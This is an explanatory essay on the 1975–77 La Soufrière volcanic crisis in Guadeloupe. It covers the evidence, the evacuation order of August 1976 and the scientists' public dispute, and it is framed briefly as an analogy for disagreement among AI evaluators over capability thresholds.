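# The 1976 Guadeloupe evacuation, the volcanologists' public dispute, and disagreement among AI evaluators

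## The volcano and what scientists could know about it in 1975

La Soufrière is an active volcano on Basse-Terre, the western half of Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean. Earthquakes beneath it grew more frequent from July 1975, and on 8 July 1976 it exploded. On 15 August the prefect, the French state's representative, ordered some 73,600 people off its flanks because the scientists advising him feared an eruption of fresh magma like the one that had wiped out a town on nearby Martinique in 1902. Between July 1976 and March 1977, 26 explosions threw out steam and old rock, but no magma reached the surface and nobody died. The evacuees waited for months while the experts argued in the media over whether the danger had been real.

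People who test AI systems can face a similar problem. A developer or an outside body runs an AI evaluation to find out what a model can do or tends to do. Whoever runs or interprets the test (the evaluator) may have to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. Guadeloupe is a well-documented case of competent experts reading the same evidence in opposite ways while a costly precaution depended on their answer.

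The summit of La Soufrière is a lava dome, a mass of stiff lava that piled up over the vent, and at 1,467 metres it is the highest point in the Lesser Antilles. The commune of Saint-Claude lies on the volcano's flanks, and Basse-Terre, Guadeloupe's administrative capital, lies below on the coast. About 75,000 people lived around the volcano at the time, according to *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008). Nobody in Guadeloupe's recorded history had seen it produce lava, but people remembered Montagne Pelée, the volcano on Martinique. On 8 May 1902 a cloud of hot gas and ash from Pelée destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre and killed about 28,000 people.

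That memory also affected the science. In *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) reconstructed the evidence available during the crisis. They report that under the predominant working hypothesis, the worst explosion, if one came at all, would come at or very near the start of an eruption, as at Pelée. If that hypothesis was right, waiting for an unmistakable sign was a bad plan, because the first such sign might be the worst explosion itself.

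### Steam and magma

A phreatic eruption is an explosion of steam. Groundwater inside a volcano can stay liquid well above 100°C because the rock and water above keep it under pressure. *The 1975–1977 crisis of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983), whose first two authors both took part in the crisis, describes how this water can erupt. When a crack opens in the roof of a hot aquifer, a layer of water-bearing rock, the pressure drops and the water flashes into steam. This takes weight off any deeper aquifer, which may then flash too. The steam shatters the porous rock around it and carries the fragments up as dust and blocks, so all the solid material is old rock. Falling blocks, mudflows and acid gas can still do harm, but mostly close to the volcano. In 1976–77, blocks landed up to 1.6 kilometres from the vent.

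In a magmatic eruption, fresh molten rock reaches the surface. How violent the eruption is depends mainly on gas, according to *Dynamismes éruptifs et zonation des risques volcaniques à la Soufrière de Guadeloupe* (1976), a hazard report that Westercamp, a geologist at the BRGM, the French geological survey, wrote for the prefecture. Magma that has already lost its gas piles up as a dome or runs out as a lava flow. Magma that still holds its gas can explode and send a pyroclastic flow, a fast, hot cloud of gas, ash and rock, down the mountain. French sources call this a "nuée ardente".

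Westercamp distinguished three ways in which a pyroclastic flow can start. At Pelée, the blast went sideways. At Soufrière of Saint Vincent, a separate volcano on an island further south, the material went straight up and fell back on the slopes. At Merapi in Java, pieces of a growing dome break off and avalanche. He put the rough limit of serious damage from an eruption of the Saint Vincent kind at six kilometres from the crater.

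A phreatic eruption does not show whether a magmatic one will follow, because the same source of heat can drive both. Rising magma heats the groundwater above it, so steam explosions may come first and the magma weeks later. But the magma may also stall on its way up, or hot gas alone may rise from a magma chamber that stays where it is, and in either case no magma erupts. To someone watching from Saint-Claude, the early stages would look much alike. Beauducel and Besson list four volcanoes where magma followed the steam explosions. After the first steam explosion, it took a little over seven weeks at Mount St. Helens in the United States in 1980, nearly ten weeks at Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, about four months at Soufrière Hills on Montserrat in 1995, and about six months at Unzen in Japan in 1990–91. All four eruptions happened after the Guadeloupe crisis, so scientists giving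 advice in 1976 could not have drawn on them.

The closest thing to a base rate came from the Lesser Antilles. Feuillard and colleagues cite a count of 16 historical eruptions at volcanoes in the arc whose deposits show recent pyroclastic flows. In 5 of the 16, flows came some time after the eruption had begun, and in at least two of those a devastating flow came less than two days after the onset. The count dates from 1978 and 1979, though a regional catalogue of eruptions had been in print since 1966. The sample is small, and a rate of a little under one in three is not grounds for either calm or certainty of disaster.

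### The eruptive record, now and then

Hincks and colleagues list ten magmatic eruptions of La Soufrière in the last 9,000 years, three of uncertain date, and eight partial collapses of the volcano. The last confirmed major magmatic eruption was in about 1530. Part of the mountain collapsed, a short-lived eruption column dropped pumice over the surroundings, pyroclastic flows ran down the slopes, and the present dome then grew in the vent. A smaller magmatic eruption may have followed before European settlers arrived in 1635. Since then the volcano has had only steam eruptions, in 1690, 1797, 1812, 1836, 1956 and 1976.

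The 1797 episode was the closest precedent for what happened in 1976. Residents felt earthquakes for about a year before the first steam and ash, and in 1798 the authorities received a written report on the outbreak. That episode, too, ended without magma. The run of five phreatic episodes offers only limited reassurance, because Hincks and colleagues warn that small eruptions before settlement left few traces, or traces that later eruptions destroyed. The apparent switch from magma to steam therefore partly reflects when people were there to record eruptions.

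Geologists worked out most of this chronology after the crisis, and estimates of the date of the last magmatic eruption have kept changing. Feuillard and colleagues dated it to 1580, plus or minus 50 years, using studies published in 1979. *The Evolution of La Grande Découverte (La Soufrière) Volcano, Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* puts the end of that activity at about 1440, and Beauducel and Besson give 1535. In 1975 scientists could consult written accounts of steam eruptions going back to the seventeenth century, but for anything older they had only incomplete fieldwork. Beauducel and Besson say that no geological map was available, although Westercamp mentions consulting one.

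Westercamp's report, dated July 1976, gives a fair idea of how limited this knowledge was. The historical record contained no magmatic eruption, so he had to infer the next one from old deposits. He lacked complete, good-quality geological sections, which made it difficult to estimate how often each kind of event had happened. He therefore rated the possibilities in words, from "very probable" to "very improbable", and called the exercise fairly subjective. He thought an eruption would most likely produce ash falls followed by mudflows, and a dome or lava flows with glowing avalanches. He knew of no deposit from a sideways, Pelée-type flow at La Soufrière. He also judged that conditions did not then favour violent phreatic explosions, but noted that the earthquakes might change this by opening up the rock. The largest phreatic explosion of the crisis came that same month, on 8 July.

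The hazard map available in 1975 was even cruder. L. Barrabé, a geology professor in Paris, had drawn it in 1960 at the prefecture's request, and it covered only pyroclastic flows of the Pelée type. Officials at an interministerial meeting asked for a more detailed map in June 1974, but the government did not commission one until April 1976, in the tenth month of the earthquakes.

The two maps reflected a disagreement about which past eruptions should be used to assess the hazard. Westercamp explained that some volcanologists expect a volcano to threaten the places it has hit in historical times. By that standard, La Soufrière in 1975 could be expected to produce only steam eruptions, the only kind in its 340 years of records. Others assume that any volcano in a region can match the region's worst historical eruption, which makes La Soufrière a possible second Pelée. Barrabé's map followed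 this reasoning. Westercamp preferred to rely on the geological history of the individual volcano, which seems the most defensible approach but had the least data available.

### Signs and instruments

Five kinds of observation could in principle help to tell a purely phreatic eruption from the beginning of a magmatic one.

- Earthquakes multiply when magma forces its way through rock, and they should become shallower as it climbs, but pressurised water and steam also crack rock, and so do ordinary regional faults.
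- Sulphur dioxide in the steam points to magma at shallow depth, although groundwater and tropical rain can wash it out, and it can also form in the air from hydrogen sulphide.
- The temperature of the steam vents shows how much heat is arriving from below, since boiling groundwater at the summit gives about 96°C and anything hotter needs an extra supply, but it does not show whether magma is moving.
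- Ground tilt can reveal a swelling body of magma, yet Feuillard and colleagues estimated that pressure high enough to crack the rock around a chamber six kilometres down could leave no measurable change at the surface.
- Fresh glass in the ash, volcanic glass from newly risen magma, is the most direct evidence that magma is near the surface, provided that analysts can distinguish it from old glass that the steam has torn out of earlier deposits.

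None of these signs is decisive alone. In 2007, for the study by Hincks and colleagues, seven volcanologists estimated how probable each of several such signs would be with and without rising magma. Even with three more decades of science, they gave wide ranges for most answers, and the study concludes that the signs are generally weak evidence for forecasting an eruption.

In 1975, scientists could not reliably measure the depth of earthquakes under the volcano, although earthquakes moving steadily upward would have been some of the best available evidence of rising magma. Seismologists find an earthquake's depth by comparing the arrival times of its waves at different stations, which must be spread widely on all sides. The first permanent seismic station near the volcano dated from 1949, and by mid-1975 there were five, but they were all within an area about five kilometres across, with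 a gap to the north. Nobody knew the structure of the underlying rock well, either. When Beauducel and Besson reviewed the network in 2008, they gave the error on the depths as a question mark.

Hincks and colleagues put the average between 1956 and June 1975 at 15 earthquakes a month, of which residents felt roughly one every five months. Feuillard and colleagues report that the count fell from more than 230 a year between 1963 and 1968 to 47 in 1974. Still, the observatory knew well enough what was normal to recognise a departure from it.

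It had no such baseline for most of the other signs. Observers had measured the temperatures of steam vents and hot springs since 1956, but they did not sample the gases regularly until 1979, and the tilt measurements that Hincks and colleagues could use begin in late August 1976, two weeks after the evacuation order. A gas analysis or tilt reading taken during a crisis is hard to interpret without readings from a quiet period. The dome now has about sixty stations, according to Boursorama's fiftieth-anniversary article, *Cinquante ans après l'éruption de 1976, la Soufrière de Guadeloupe*.

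### Who held which office

Only the prefect could order an evacuation. Scientists from several institutions advised him. Michel Feuillard, who ran the observatory in Saint-Claude, was the closest to the volcano. The observatory belonged to the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris (IPGP), so its management was some 7,000 kilometres away. Georges Jobert directed the IPGP until 1 August 1976. Claude Allègre, a geochemist, took over on 8 August, one week before the evacuation order. This made him the superior of Haroun Tazieff, who headed the IPGP's volcano observatories and was already famous in France for his films about volcanoes.

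Two of the other main advisers came from outside the IPGP. Robert Brousse, a Paris-based specialist in volcanic rocks, headed a scientific committee that the French government had appointed. He and Tazieff were the most prominent visiting experts, but Tazieff came at the prefect's request. John Tomblin, who led the seismic research unit in Trinidad and knew the volcanoes of the whole island arc, arrived on 3 August 1976 at the prefect's invitation. Tazieff, who was leaving for Ecuador, had recommended him. The BRGM supplied the hazard maps. Residents had no regular source of information about the volcano before the crisis, and Beauducel and Besson describe the prevention of volcanic risk as non-existent.

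Tazieff later became the best-known advocate of the view that the danger was small, but he did not think such judgements were always easy. In a report of 23 July 1976, two weeks after the first explosion, he wrote that everyone had been exceptionally lucky that month (Tazieff, 1976). People had fled in daylight and good weather, and the optimistic forecast had been easy to make. He expected the diagnosis to be much more delicate if a longer and stronger eruption came, at La Soufrière or at Pelée.

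## From the first earthquakes to the evacuation order, July 1975 to August 1976

Between 24 and 26 July 1975, the observatory in Saint-Claude recorded 30 earthquakes under La Soufrière, twice its usual monthly total. Residents felt one of them. The observatory went on internal alert, and the monthly count kept rising through the autumn.

A second swarm of 296 earthquakes, four of them felt, ran from 13 November to 30 December. On its first day Feuillard warned the prefect that the unrest could lead to an eruption, and the prefect asked for a contingency plan the same day. These dates come from the timeline that Hincks and colleagues compiled. To their credit, officials began preparing for an evacuation almost eight months before the first explosion.

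The figures circulating at the time could be quite different from those in later tables. The April 1976 entry in the Smithsonian's *Soufrière Guadeloupe 1976 eruption*, a series of monthly bulletins from the crisis, gives only 55 earthquakes for November and December together.

### A plan, a map and a request for zero risk

Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, write that no well-founded and accepted emergency plan for the volcano existed before the crisis. The civil protection service therefore had to write one while the earthquakes continued, using ORSEC, the French framework for organising disaster relief. A first draft was ready on 10 January 1976, and on 4 February it went to the local authorities for confidential review.

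Most residents first became aware of the volcano on 31 December 1975, when they felt two earthquakes, according to *Les événements de 1976 en Guadeloupe* (de Vanssay, 1979), a sociology thesis whose chronology rests on newspapers, radio recordings and interviews. The first real fright came on the night of 24 March 1976. The observatory recorded 220 earthquakes in 24 hours, people felt a dozen of them, and about 200 residents left the area.

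Officials tried to calm the rest through *France-Antilles*, the island's only daily newspaper. On 29 March they said in the paper that southern Guadeloupe could not explode within 24 hours, and that people would have 72 hours to reach safety after the authorities decided to evacuate. In August the last 40,000 people had about twelve hours to reach safety.

De Vanssay describes two conflicting fears that took hold that spring. One was a repeat of the 1902 disaster at Montagne Pelée. The other was that the government would use the volcano as an excuse to stop investing in Basse-Terre, where the economy was already weak. People with the second fear had a reason to distrust anyone who emphasized the danger.

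The prefect formally issued the plan on 29 March. It marked out the area at risk and named the evacuation centres. Tazieff arrived at about the same time for a 48-hour visit, with Jobert of the IPGP and Aubert, a senior official at INAG, the national institute for astronomy and geophysics. Tazieff judged the danger neither imminent nor even certain. But he protested that the observatory had too little equipment and too few staff to watch the volcano properly, and he asked for a geological study and for wider bridges in case of an evacuation. One newspaper commented that a lack of resources had kept him from being as reassuring as people had hoped.

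The April forecasts all left open whether the volcano would erupt. J. Dorel of the IPGP saw no important risk at the time but thought it impossible to forecast months or years ahead. At a meeting in Paris on 20 April, Tazieff called the unrest unexceptional, but said he could not rule out a serious outcome and asked for major precautions. Feuillard told people on 23 April that the situation was serious but not critical, and that nothing was likely for four months if the current trend continued. A week later he considered an eruption probable in July or August if the unrest went on. His two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second proved more accurate.

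The prefect made the contingency plan public at a press conference on 23 April. The President of France visited Guadeloupe on 22 May and asked for a "zero risk" policy, according to the timeline by Hincks and colleagues. Beauducel and Besson date the request to April and phrase it as "zero fatality". To guarantee that nobody died, the prefect would have to evacuate whenever scientists could not rule out a deadly eruption, however unlikely they thought it was.

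The BRGM sent the prefect a version of its hazard map on 2 June. Feuillard objected on 14 June that the map exaggerated the risk of pyroclastic flows, and he asked for it to include ashfall and mudflows. Westercamp's July report, which emphasized ash and mudflows, is consistent with that request. The prefect did not receive the official map until 6 September, three weeks after he had evacuated the area.

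Two months after raising this objection, Feuillard joined the scientists who asked for the evacuation. He had not expected from the start that the volcano would erupt as Pelée had.

### Four flat months

Seismic activity increased over about a year before the first explosion, as Feuillard and colleagues describe, but it did not keep increasing in the last four months. The third swarm, from 1 March to 7 July, brought 2,713 earthquakes, at a monthly rate some 40 to 50 times the baseline but with no upward trend. Hincks and colleagues give the following monthly totals.

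| Month (1976) | Recorded earthquakes | Felt by residents |
|---|---|---|
| March | 607 | 22 |
| April | 747 | 14 |
| May | 611 | 9 |
| June | 668 | 14 |
| July | 1,220 | 20 |
| August | 5,989 | at least 41 |

Little had changed at the surface either, and the steam vents looked the same as before. On 9 June a small landslide occurred on a fault south-east of the dome, and observers found new cracks in the road at the dome's foot. Schools closed for the summer, and Feuillard left for a scientific congress and then an expedition to Etna. He was back by 2 July, when he sent the authorities a second report on the crisis.

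### The explosion of 8 July

La Soufrière exploded shortly before 9 a.m. on 8 July 1976. It was the volcano's first surface activity since 1956 and produced about 60 per cent of the solid material ejected during the crisis. A fracture some 400 metres long opened on the south-eastern side of the dome. A cold cloud of ash and rock ran about a kilometre along the ground, and a mudflow travelled 3.5 kilometres. Ash fell on the west coast, one to two centimetres deep near the town of Basse-Terre, and darkened the area for 20 to 40 minutes, depending on the source.

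Feuillard climbed to the summit alone. He concluded that the eruption was phreatic and stronger than the one in 1956, and that there was no immediate danger. By then people were already leaving. Some 25,000 fled without any order, and by noon the area was almost deserted. There were few accidents, but families lost track of one another on the road, and the radio relayed messages between them all day. Some people slept in their cars or in fields.

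The contingency plan had two levels of alert. The prefect, Jean-Claude Aurousseau, triggered neither, but he moved 1,400 people out of the hospitals on 9 and 10 July and emptied the prison. On 10 July he asked the population to return to normal life, but few did so straight away. Tazieff arrived on 13 July with a team of chemists and about a tonne of equipment. Brousse and people from the BRGM also came. Olivier Stirn, the government minister for the overseas departments, followed on 15 July and insisted on going up the volcano. When he left two days later, he declared that Guadeloupe had beaten its volcano. By 22 July almost everyone was home, though people from Saint-Claude held out longer and asked for guarantees of safety and work.

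The scientists agreed on what had happened on 8 July but disagreed about what might come next. The Smithsonian's early bulletins report a steam eruption with no new magma and compare it with earlier eruptions at La Soufrière. Tazieff said publicly that people should not have fled and that the volcano by its nature was in no danger of producing a nuée ardente. Others there did not share that view.

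### Tazieff's rolling week

Tazieff set out his advice in the IPGP's *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière* (1976), dated 23 July. He put the probability of an eruption within the next several days at almost nil. If one did begin, he expected at least two days between the first eruptive signs and any violent climax. He therefore expected about a week of calm, counted from 17 July, and advised people to resume normal life and work. He wrote that the week renewed automatically every day, as long as no eruptive event changed the situation.

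His reasons came from several kinds of evidence:

- La Soufrière had no violent eruption in its written history, and earthquake crises elsewhere in the Antilles, such as one on Montserrat, had passed without any eruption.
- Deposits of pumice and pyroclastic flows made up less than a quarter of the volcano, according to Westercamp's study.
- The earthquakes lay two to six kilometres down, so magma as stiff as La Soufrière's would need months at least, and more probably years, to get near the surface.
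- The explosion had been short, had followed an old fracture and had thrown out only old rock, at temperatures no higher than that of boiling water.
- The water coming out of the vents had become much less acid in four days, from pH 1.1 on 14 July to 4.6 on 17 July.

He attached several warnings to his all-clear, which covered the foot of the volcano but not the summit. The earthquakes were continuing, and he did not know what they meant. The vents were giving off a fairly high proportion of sulphurous gas, and mudflows remained possible. If a new eruptive phase began, as many competent people as possible would be needed to monitor it. He concluded that the situation was reassuring in the short term, but that Guadeloupe had to take its volcanic risks seriously in the longer term.

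The IPG report is more careful than Tazieff's statements to the press. He explained that he had taken a "categorical" position to shorten the voluntary evacuation as much as possible. That choice is defensible, but it meant that the public heard the conclusion without most of its conditions.

The rolling week also had a weakness. The forecast was good only until an eruptive event changed the situation, and Tazieff had not specified what kind of event would do that. Ash fell on Matouba, a village above Saint-Claude, on the evening of 24 July, one day after the date on the report. More explosions followed on 25 and 27 July, and on 26 July the observatory recorded 257 earthquakes. The people of Matouba left again. When the prefect consulted him on 26 July, Tazieff answered that this was a repetition of 8 July and not a worsening, but someone else could have concluded from the same ash that the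 forecast no longer held.

The sources appear to disagree about when Tazieff left Guadeloupe. The title of his report dates the mission from 13 to 24 July, but the text says he left for mainland France on 17 July. De Vanssay also writes that he left that day, with Brousse, Aubert and Jobert. Hincks and colleagues, however, write that he reassured the prefect on 26 July and left for Ecuador. Most of the conflict disappears if he left the island on 17 July and reassured the prefect on 26 July, presumably from France, before going to Ecuador. Six specialists stayed on the island for about ten days after he left to finish the measurements, which may explain the later date in the report's title. So when Tazieff, the best-known of the scientists who thought the danger small, set off for Ecuador, he had not seen the volcano since 17 July, and he could not easily be consulted in the weeks that followed.

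### 9 to 14 August

In the first week of August the observatory recorded about 70 earthquakes a day. People spread rumours of a tidal wave and of hundreds of coffins arriving from France, and the prefect publicly condemned them for it.

The next explosion came on the evening of 9 August, with a strong shock, a cloud of ash and a mudflow that carried blocks of more than 100 kilograms. On 10 August Tomblin, who had been on the island for a week, put the probability that magma was present at 0.25 and the probability of a large eruption if it was present at 0.5, which gives a combined probability of one in eight. None of the other advisers is on record as giving numerical estimates at this stage.

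On 12 August the volcano began to emit ash again, and the observatory counted 347 earthquakes. Reports spread that the ash contained glass, which would mean that magma was rising. The prefect asked Paris for a team of specialists, and that evening he evacuated Matouba and parts of Saint-Claude. De Vanssay describes these decisions as improvised, one at a time, while the situation worsened.

Two events on 13 August changed the assessment. An analysis put the share of fresh glass in the ash at 40 per cent, a finding that later work overturned. Brousse also returned from Paris, landing at about one o'clock and reaching the volcano with his team by three. They found that conditions had worsened considerably, and Brousse judged that the steam phase had given way to a much more serious magmatic one. According to Hincks and colleagues, he confirmed Feuillard and Tomblin's view that the unrest was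 serious and escalating, that there was magma at depth, and that an eruption could be imminent.

Within hours, at half past five, the prefect ordered the sick, the elderly and the residents of Baillif to leave. Two hours later he extended the order to everyone in the south of Basse-Terre except civil servants. He also closed the main road between Saint-Claude and Matouba to all but official traffic. About 33,600 people left between 12 August and the general order.

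The next day was fairly quiet apart from continuing ash. At six in the evening the prefect requisitioned boats and sent them towards the town of Basse-Terre, so he was clearly preparing for a full evacuation before the scientists asked him for one.

### The order of 15 August

At seven in the morning on Sunday 15 August, Brousse called the scientists and the prefect together. He told them that the ash falling on Guadeloupe was very similar to the ash from Pelée before the 1902 eruption, a comparison he had made overnight from his own papers. He then telephoned Aubert in Paris for his agreement, and the prefect informed the President and the Prime Minister by telex.

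This account, in which Brousse takes the lead, comes from de Vanssay, who interviewed Feuillard. In the timeline by Hincks and colleagues, Feuillard, Brousse and Tomblin made the request jointly. They spoke of an "irreversible process", warned that a sideways pyroclastic flow could strike anywhere and asked for the whole risk area to be evacuated. Both versions may well be true. The word "irreversible" is striking because five days earlier Tomblin had thought it more likely than not that there was no magma. It also implied that rising magma could not stall, yet stalled magma is one of the two explanations that volcanologists still consider for what happened.

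The prefect ordered the evacuation at 8.40 and announced it on the radio a few minutes later. It covered everything from Capesterre on the east coast to Vieux-Habitants on the west, and it activated the second alert level of the contingency plan. Entering the zone now required a pass from the prefecture, and anyone inside had to obey the civil and military authorities. Brousse also went on air and said that everything looked as if magma had been rising for a year, repeating the comparison with 1902. That afternoon he argued that an exceptionally large seismic crisis must logically lead to an exceptionally large explosion.

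In *L'affaire de la Soufrière*, Sabroux, a volcanologist who witnessed the dispute and sympathised with Tazieff, recalls the front page of *France-Antilles* on the day of the evacuation. The banner headline was "Nous courons à la catastrophe" ("we are heading for catastrophe"), and the newspaper raised the possibility of an explosion as powerful as several atomic bombs. Sabroux thinks the evacuation followed naturally from the zero-risk policy chosen in Paris.

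Something like three-quarters of August's earthquakes came after the order, so the scientists had much less seismic evidence that morning than the month's total suggests. Accounts of the crisis often give that total, 5,989, which is about 400 times the baseline. Hincks and colleagues give an average of 1,194 earthquakes a month for the three months up to 13 August. Subtracting June, July and a proportionate share of May leaves roughly 1,300 for the first 13 days of August. That is around 100 a day, still a steep rise from 40 a day in July. Many of the later earthquakes came in the swarms of 16–17 and 24 August.

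About 40,000 people were still in the zone when the order came. The authorities requisitioned every means of transport. Buses drove round the streets to pick up people without cars, and 2,500 people left by sea from Basse-Terre and Trois-Rivières. Some people packed a few suitcases in a hurry and others took nothing. Traffic thinned out from about six in the evening, and by nine or ten only the 2,000 or so people who had refused to go were left in the zone. No one was injured during the evacuation.

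This time the plan succeeded in moving people. Schools sheltered 18,500 people that night but had far too few beds. The other 50,000 or so must have found room elsewhere, many with relatives and friends. The prefecture also moved to Pointe-à-Pitre. De Vanssay reports that people generally felt relieved, because they believed the eruption was about to happen and expected to be away for a few days.

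The Conseil d'État (1983), France's highest administrative court, rejected a challenge to the evacuation order on the ground that exceptional circumstances had justified the prefect's measures. The judges described Tazieff's July report as moderately optimistic and the other specialists' later conclusions as alarming. They also wrote that those specialists had announced a major eruption for 15 August. The chronologies by de Vanssay and by Hincks and colleagues contain no forecast of an eruption on a specific day, so the judges seem to have overstated the precision of the warnings.

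### How many people left

Published counts of the evacuees run from 70,000 to 73,600. Sabroux gives 70,000, and Komorowski and colleagues give about 70,000. De Vanssay and the Smithsonian give 72,000, and Beauducel and Besson give 73,000. The figure of 73,600 comes from the timeline by Hincks and colleagues. It is the sum of the 33,600 people who had left since 12 August and the 40,000 who remained to be moved on the 15th.

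Rounding explains part of the spread, since even the 73,600 is the sum of two estimates. The sources may also have counted those who stayed differently. The order applied to 73,600 people, but about 2,000 refused to leave, so the number who left would be about 71,600, close to de Vanssay's 72,000. Alternatively, the difference may come from the 1,500 residents of Vieux-Fort, at the southern tip of the island, who the Smithsonian reports left only on 17 August. Adding them to 72,000 gives 73,500. None of the sources explains its figure, so neither possibility can be confirmed. The differences are small, at most 5 per cent.

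Nearly half of the evacuees left in the three days before 15 August, some of them before any order reached them, though accounts often misleadingly imply that everyone left on that day. The early departures also help to explain how the authorities managed the evacuation. Beauducel and Besson estimate that a complete evacuation would take three days, the same length of time as from the evening of 12 August to the evening of 15 August.

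### 16 August

The strongest earthquake of the crisis came the day after the evacuation. It had a magnitude of 4.2, first reported as 4.6, and people felt it as far away as Pointe-à-Pitre. The observatory recorded 725 earthquakes within 24 hours. De Vanssay also reports that the scientists still at Fort Saint-Charles, in the town of Basse-Terre, fled in panic after a very strong explosion at eight that evening. But Hincks and colleagues list no explosion between 9 and 21 August, so the scientists were probably fleeing an earthquake.

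Brousse now said that magmatic gases were present, and he expected an explosion of "30 Mt", presumably megatons of TNT. At 11 p.m. he announced that events were accelerating as he had feared and that nobody would be allowed into the zone. The prefect ordered the observatory staff out for 24 hours and put the probability that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Six days earlier, the only adviser to give figures had put the chance of a large eruption at 1 in 8.

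## The evidence and the two ways of reading it

Before 15 August 1976, the case for evacuation rested mainly on the earthquakes and the ash. Most of the tilt and magnetic instruments arrived in the second half of August, too late to inform the decision to evacuate, though their readings could help decide how long people should stay away. Almost every measurement could be interpreted as either alarming or reassuring. Later work has settled a few of these disagreements.

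### Glass in the ash

The most direct sign of magma was a report on 13 August that 40 per cent of the ash was fresh glass. The *Timeline of the volcanic crisis from July 1975*, a table by Hincks and colleagues, describes this glass as full of bubbles. The ash of 8 July had contained only old rock, so the volcano seemed to have changed in five weeks.

Similar reports followed. The Smithsonian bulletins mention a chemical analysis on 17 August that pointed to andesitic magma at about 900°C, and more and larger glass shards on 25 August. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which had sent a team to the island, got very different results.

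| Ash from | Fresh glass reported during the crisis | Los Alamos result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | none | none |
| 12 August | 40% | no figure |
| 26 August | about 50% | no figure |
| 30–31 August | 80–85% | none |
| 30 September | no figure | none (4% altered glass) |
| 15 October | no figure | none (1% altered glass) |

In *What is to be forecast*, a short paper on the lessons of the crisis, Tazieff (1979) gives the mistaken share as 60 per cent and attributes that figure to a 1976 report by Allègre.

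The two results for the explosion of 30 August contradicted each other. Los Alamos found that 95 per cent of its sample was altered material, mainly fine clay and pyrite, and the rest was fragments of rock and crystals. On 19 September, more than five weeks after the first report of fresh glass, the laboratory announced that the ash of 8 July also contained no fresh glass. The Smithsonian's bulletin for September withdrew the earlier reports.

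According to Feuillard and colleagues, the high figures arose because people at the observatory examined the ash hastily and mistook clumps of clay for glass. The mistake is understandable, because the typical grain was only 0.01 to 0.04 millimetres across and the ash stuck together in muddy lumps.

But IPGP researchers using electron microscopes and microprobes, which measure the chemistry of a single grain, always found some real, unaltered glass, less than 10 per cent. They first thought it might come from new magma, but abandoned the idea when they found similar material on the ground around the volcano. They concluded that the steam had probably picked it up from old rock.

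Westercamp (1977) reached the same conclusion from the chemistry in *Levés géologiques, évaluation et zonation des risques volcaniques à la Soufrière*. In a correction attached to the report, he noted that this glass was 72 to 73 per cent silica, far more than the volcano's lavas usually contain. He took it to be the last liquid left between the crystals when old lavas solidified. Unaltered lavas of any age on Basse-Terre keep such glass, so glass can look fresh without being new. Magma that has partly crystallised on its way up also contains a silica-rich liquid, so the silica figure is not decisive, and the matching material around the volcano is better evidence.

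Old glass could also explain the analysis of 17 August. A grain's chemistry can indicate how hot the original magma was, but it would look much the same whether the magma had cooled the week before or four centuries earlier.

The IPGP reported "always a little" and Los Alamos "none", but the two groups may have seen the same grains and classified them differently. Los Alamos classed 18 to 20 per cent of the autumn ash as rock fragments, mostly of a glassy lava.

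The correction removed the only evidence that magma was close to the surface, but it did not rule out magma further down. Feuillard and colleagues traced the ash to a single layer less than a kilometre deep, where acid water at 100–200°C had turned much of the rock to clay. The chemistry matched L'Échelle, an older peak beside the dome, better than La Soufrière. Ash from such a shallow source could not show what was heating the water from below.

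### Earthquakes

The network recorded more than 16,000 earthquakes during the crisis, but seismologists calculated positions for only about 350 of them. These lay under an oval area of roughly ten by six kilometres, centred a kilometre north-west of the dome. Most were between one and five kilometres below sea level.

The scientists who feared an eruption took the large and growing number of shocks to mean that magma was forcing its way up. Tazieff quotes an unnamed volcanologist who argued from the accumulated energy that "nothing but a catastrophe could follow". But nobody knew that energy at all precisely. The University of the West Indies calculated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ ergs for 7 to 16 August alone. Dorel of the IPGP later put the total for the sixteen months from November 1975 to February 1977 at 1.9 × 10¹⁸ ergs, about a twelfth of the university's figure for ten days.

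The earthquakes were also a poor guide to the explosions. Feuillard and colleagues counted 30 shocks above magnitude 3 with no increase in eruptive activity in the days before or after them. They could not connect the explosion of 8 July with any particularly large shock.

Dorel concluded in 1977 that the changes in earthquake depth over the crisis were not meaningful, and Feuillard and colleagues found that the monthly averages stayed constant within the margin of error. But the reported depths must have been frightening to follow from day to day. On 17 August the Smithsonian gave them as one to three kilometres. On 21 August they were reported to be at or above sea level, inside the mountain, and a few days later some were reported 300 metres above sea level. By 9 September the average was back down to 3.4 kilometres, based on three earthquakes. The calculations used estimated wave speeds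 that may have been too high.

Tazieff drew the opposite conclusion from the same earthquakes. He argued that rock has to be solid to break, so there could be no molten body between two and six kilometres down, where the shocks occurred. Magma above two kilometres would have heated the steam vents and changed their gases, and he said neither had happened. He concluded that any magma must be at least six kilometres deep.

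This argument works against a large pool of magma, but not against a narrow sheet cracking its way up through solid rock. Feuillard and colleagues thought such an intrusion was unlikely but possible, and that a small one would have produced no measurable change at the surface.

In the IPG report of July 1976, Tazieff allowed that the earthquakes might mark the top of a slowly rising column of magma. Beauducel and Besson write that he was reassured that year partly because the earthquakes were not getting shallower. But in his 1979 paper, he wrote that stiff magma probably rises too slowly to produce swarms that become visibly shallower. If so, the absence of such a change in 1976 was no evidence against stiff magma.

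Some earthquakes did move upwards, though much too fast for stiff magma. Hirn and Michel showed in 1979 that in several swarms, including those of 26 July and 16–17 August, the shocks started about six kilometres down and climbed towards the surface within hours or tens of minutes. Feuillard and colleagues concluded that gas from a magma chamber had probably opened the cracks and then mixed with groundwater. They also argued that exploding steam could not by itself cause earthquakes deeper than about one kilometre. These deep, rising shocks are probably the best evidence that the crisis had a deep cause, although they suggest rising gas more than rising magma.

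### Gas and heat

Tazieff thought gas was the most informative thing to measure, because it drives an eruption. He reported that the steam vents emitted 99 per cent water and 0.9 per cent carbon dioxide, with traces of hydrogen sulphide, hydrogen and methane, and that this composition had not changed for three years. The vents were below 200°C, which he considered far too cool for fresh magma to be nearby. A team from the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, also reported on 21 September finding no sign of new magmatic gas.

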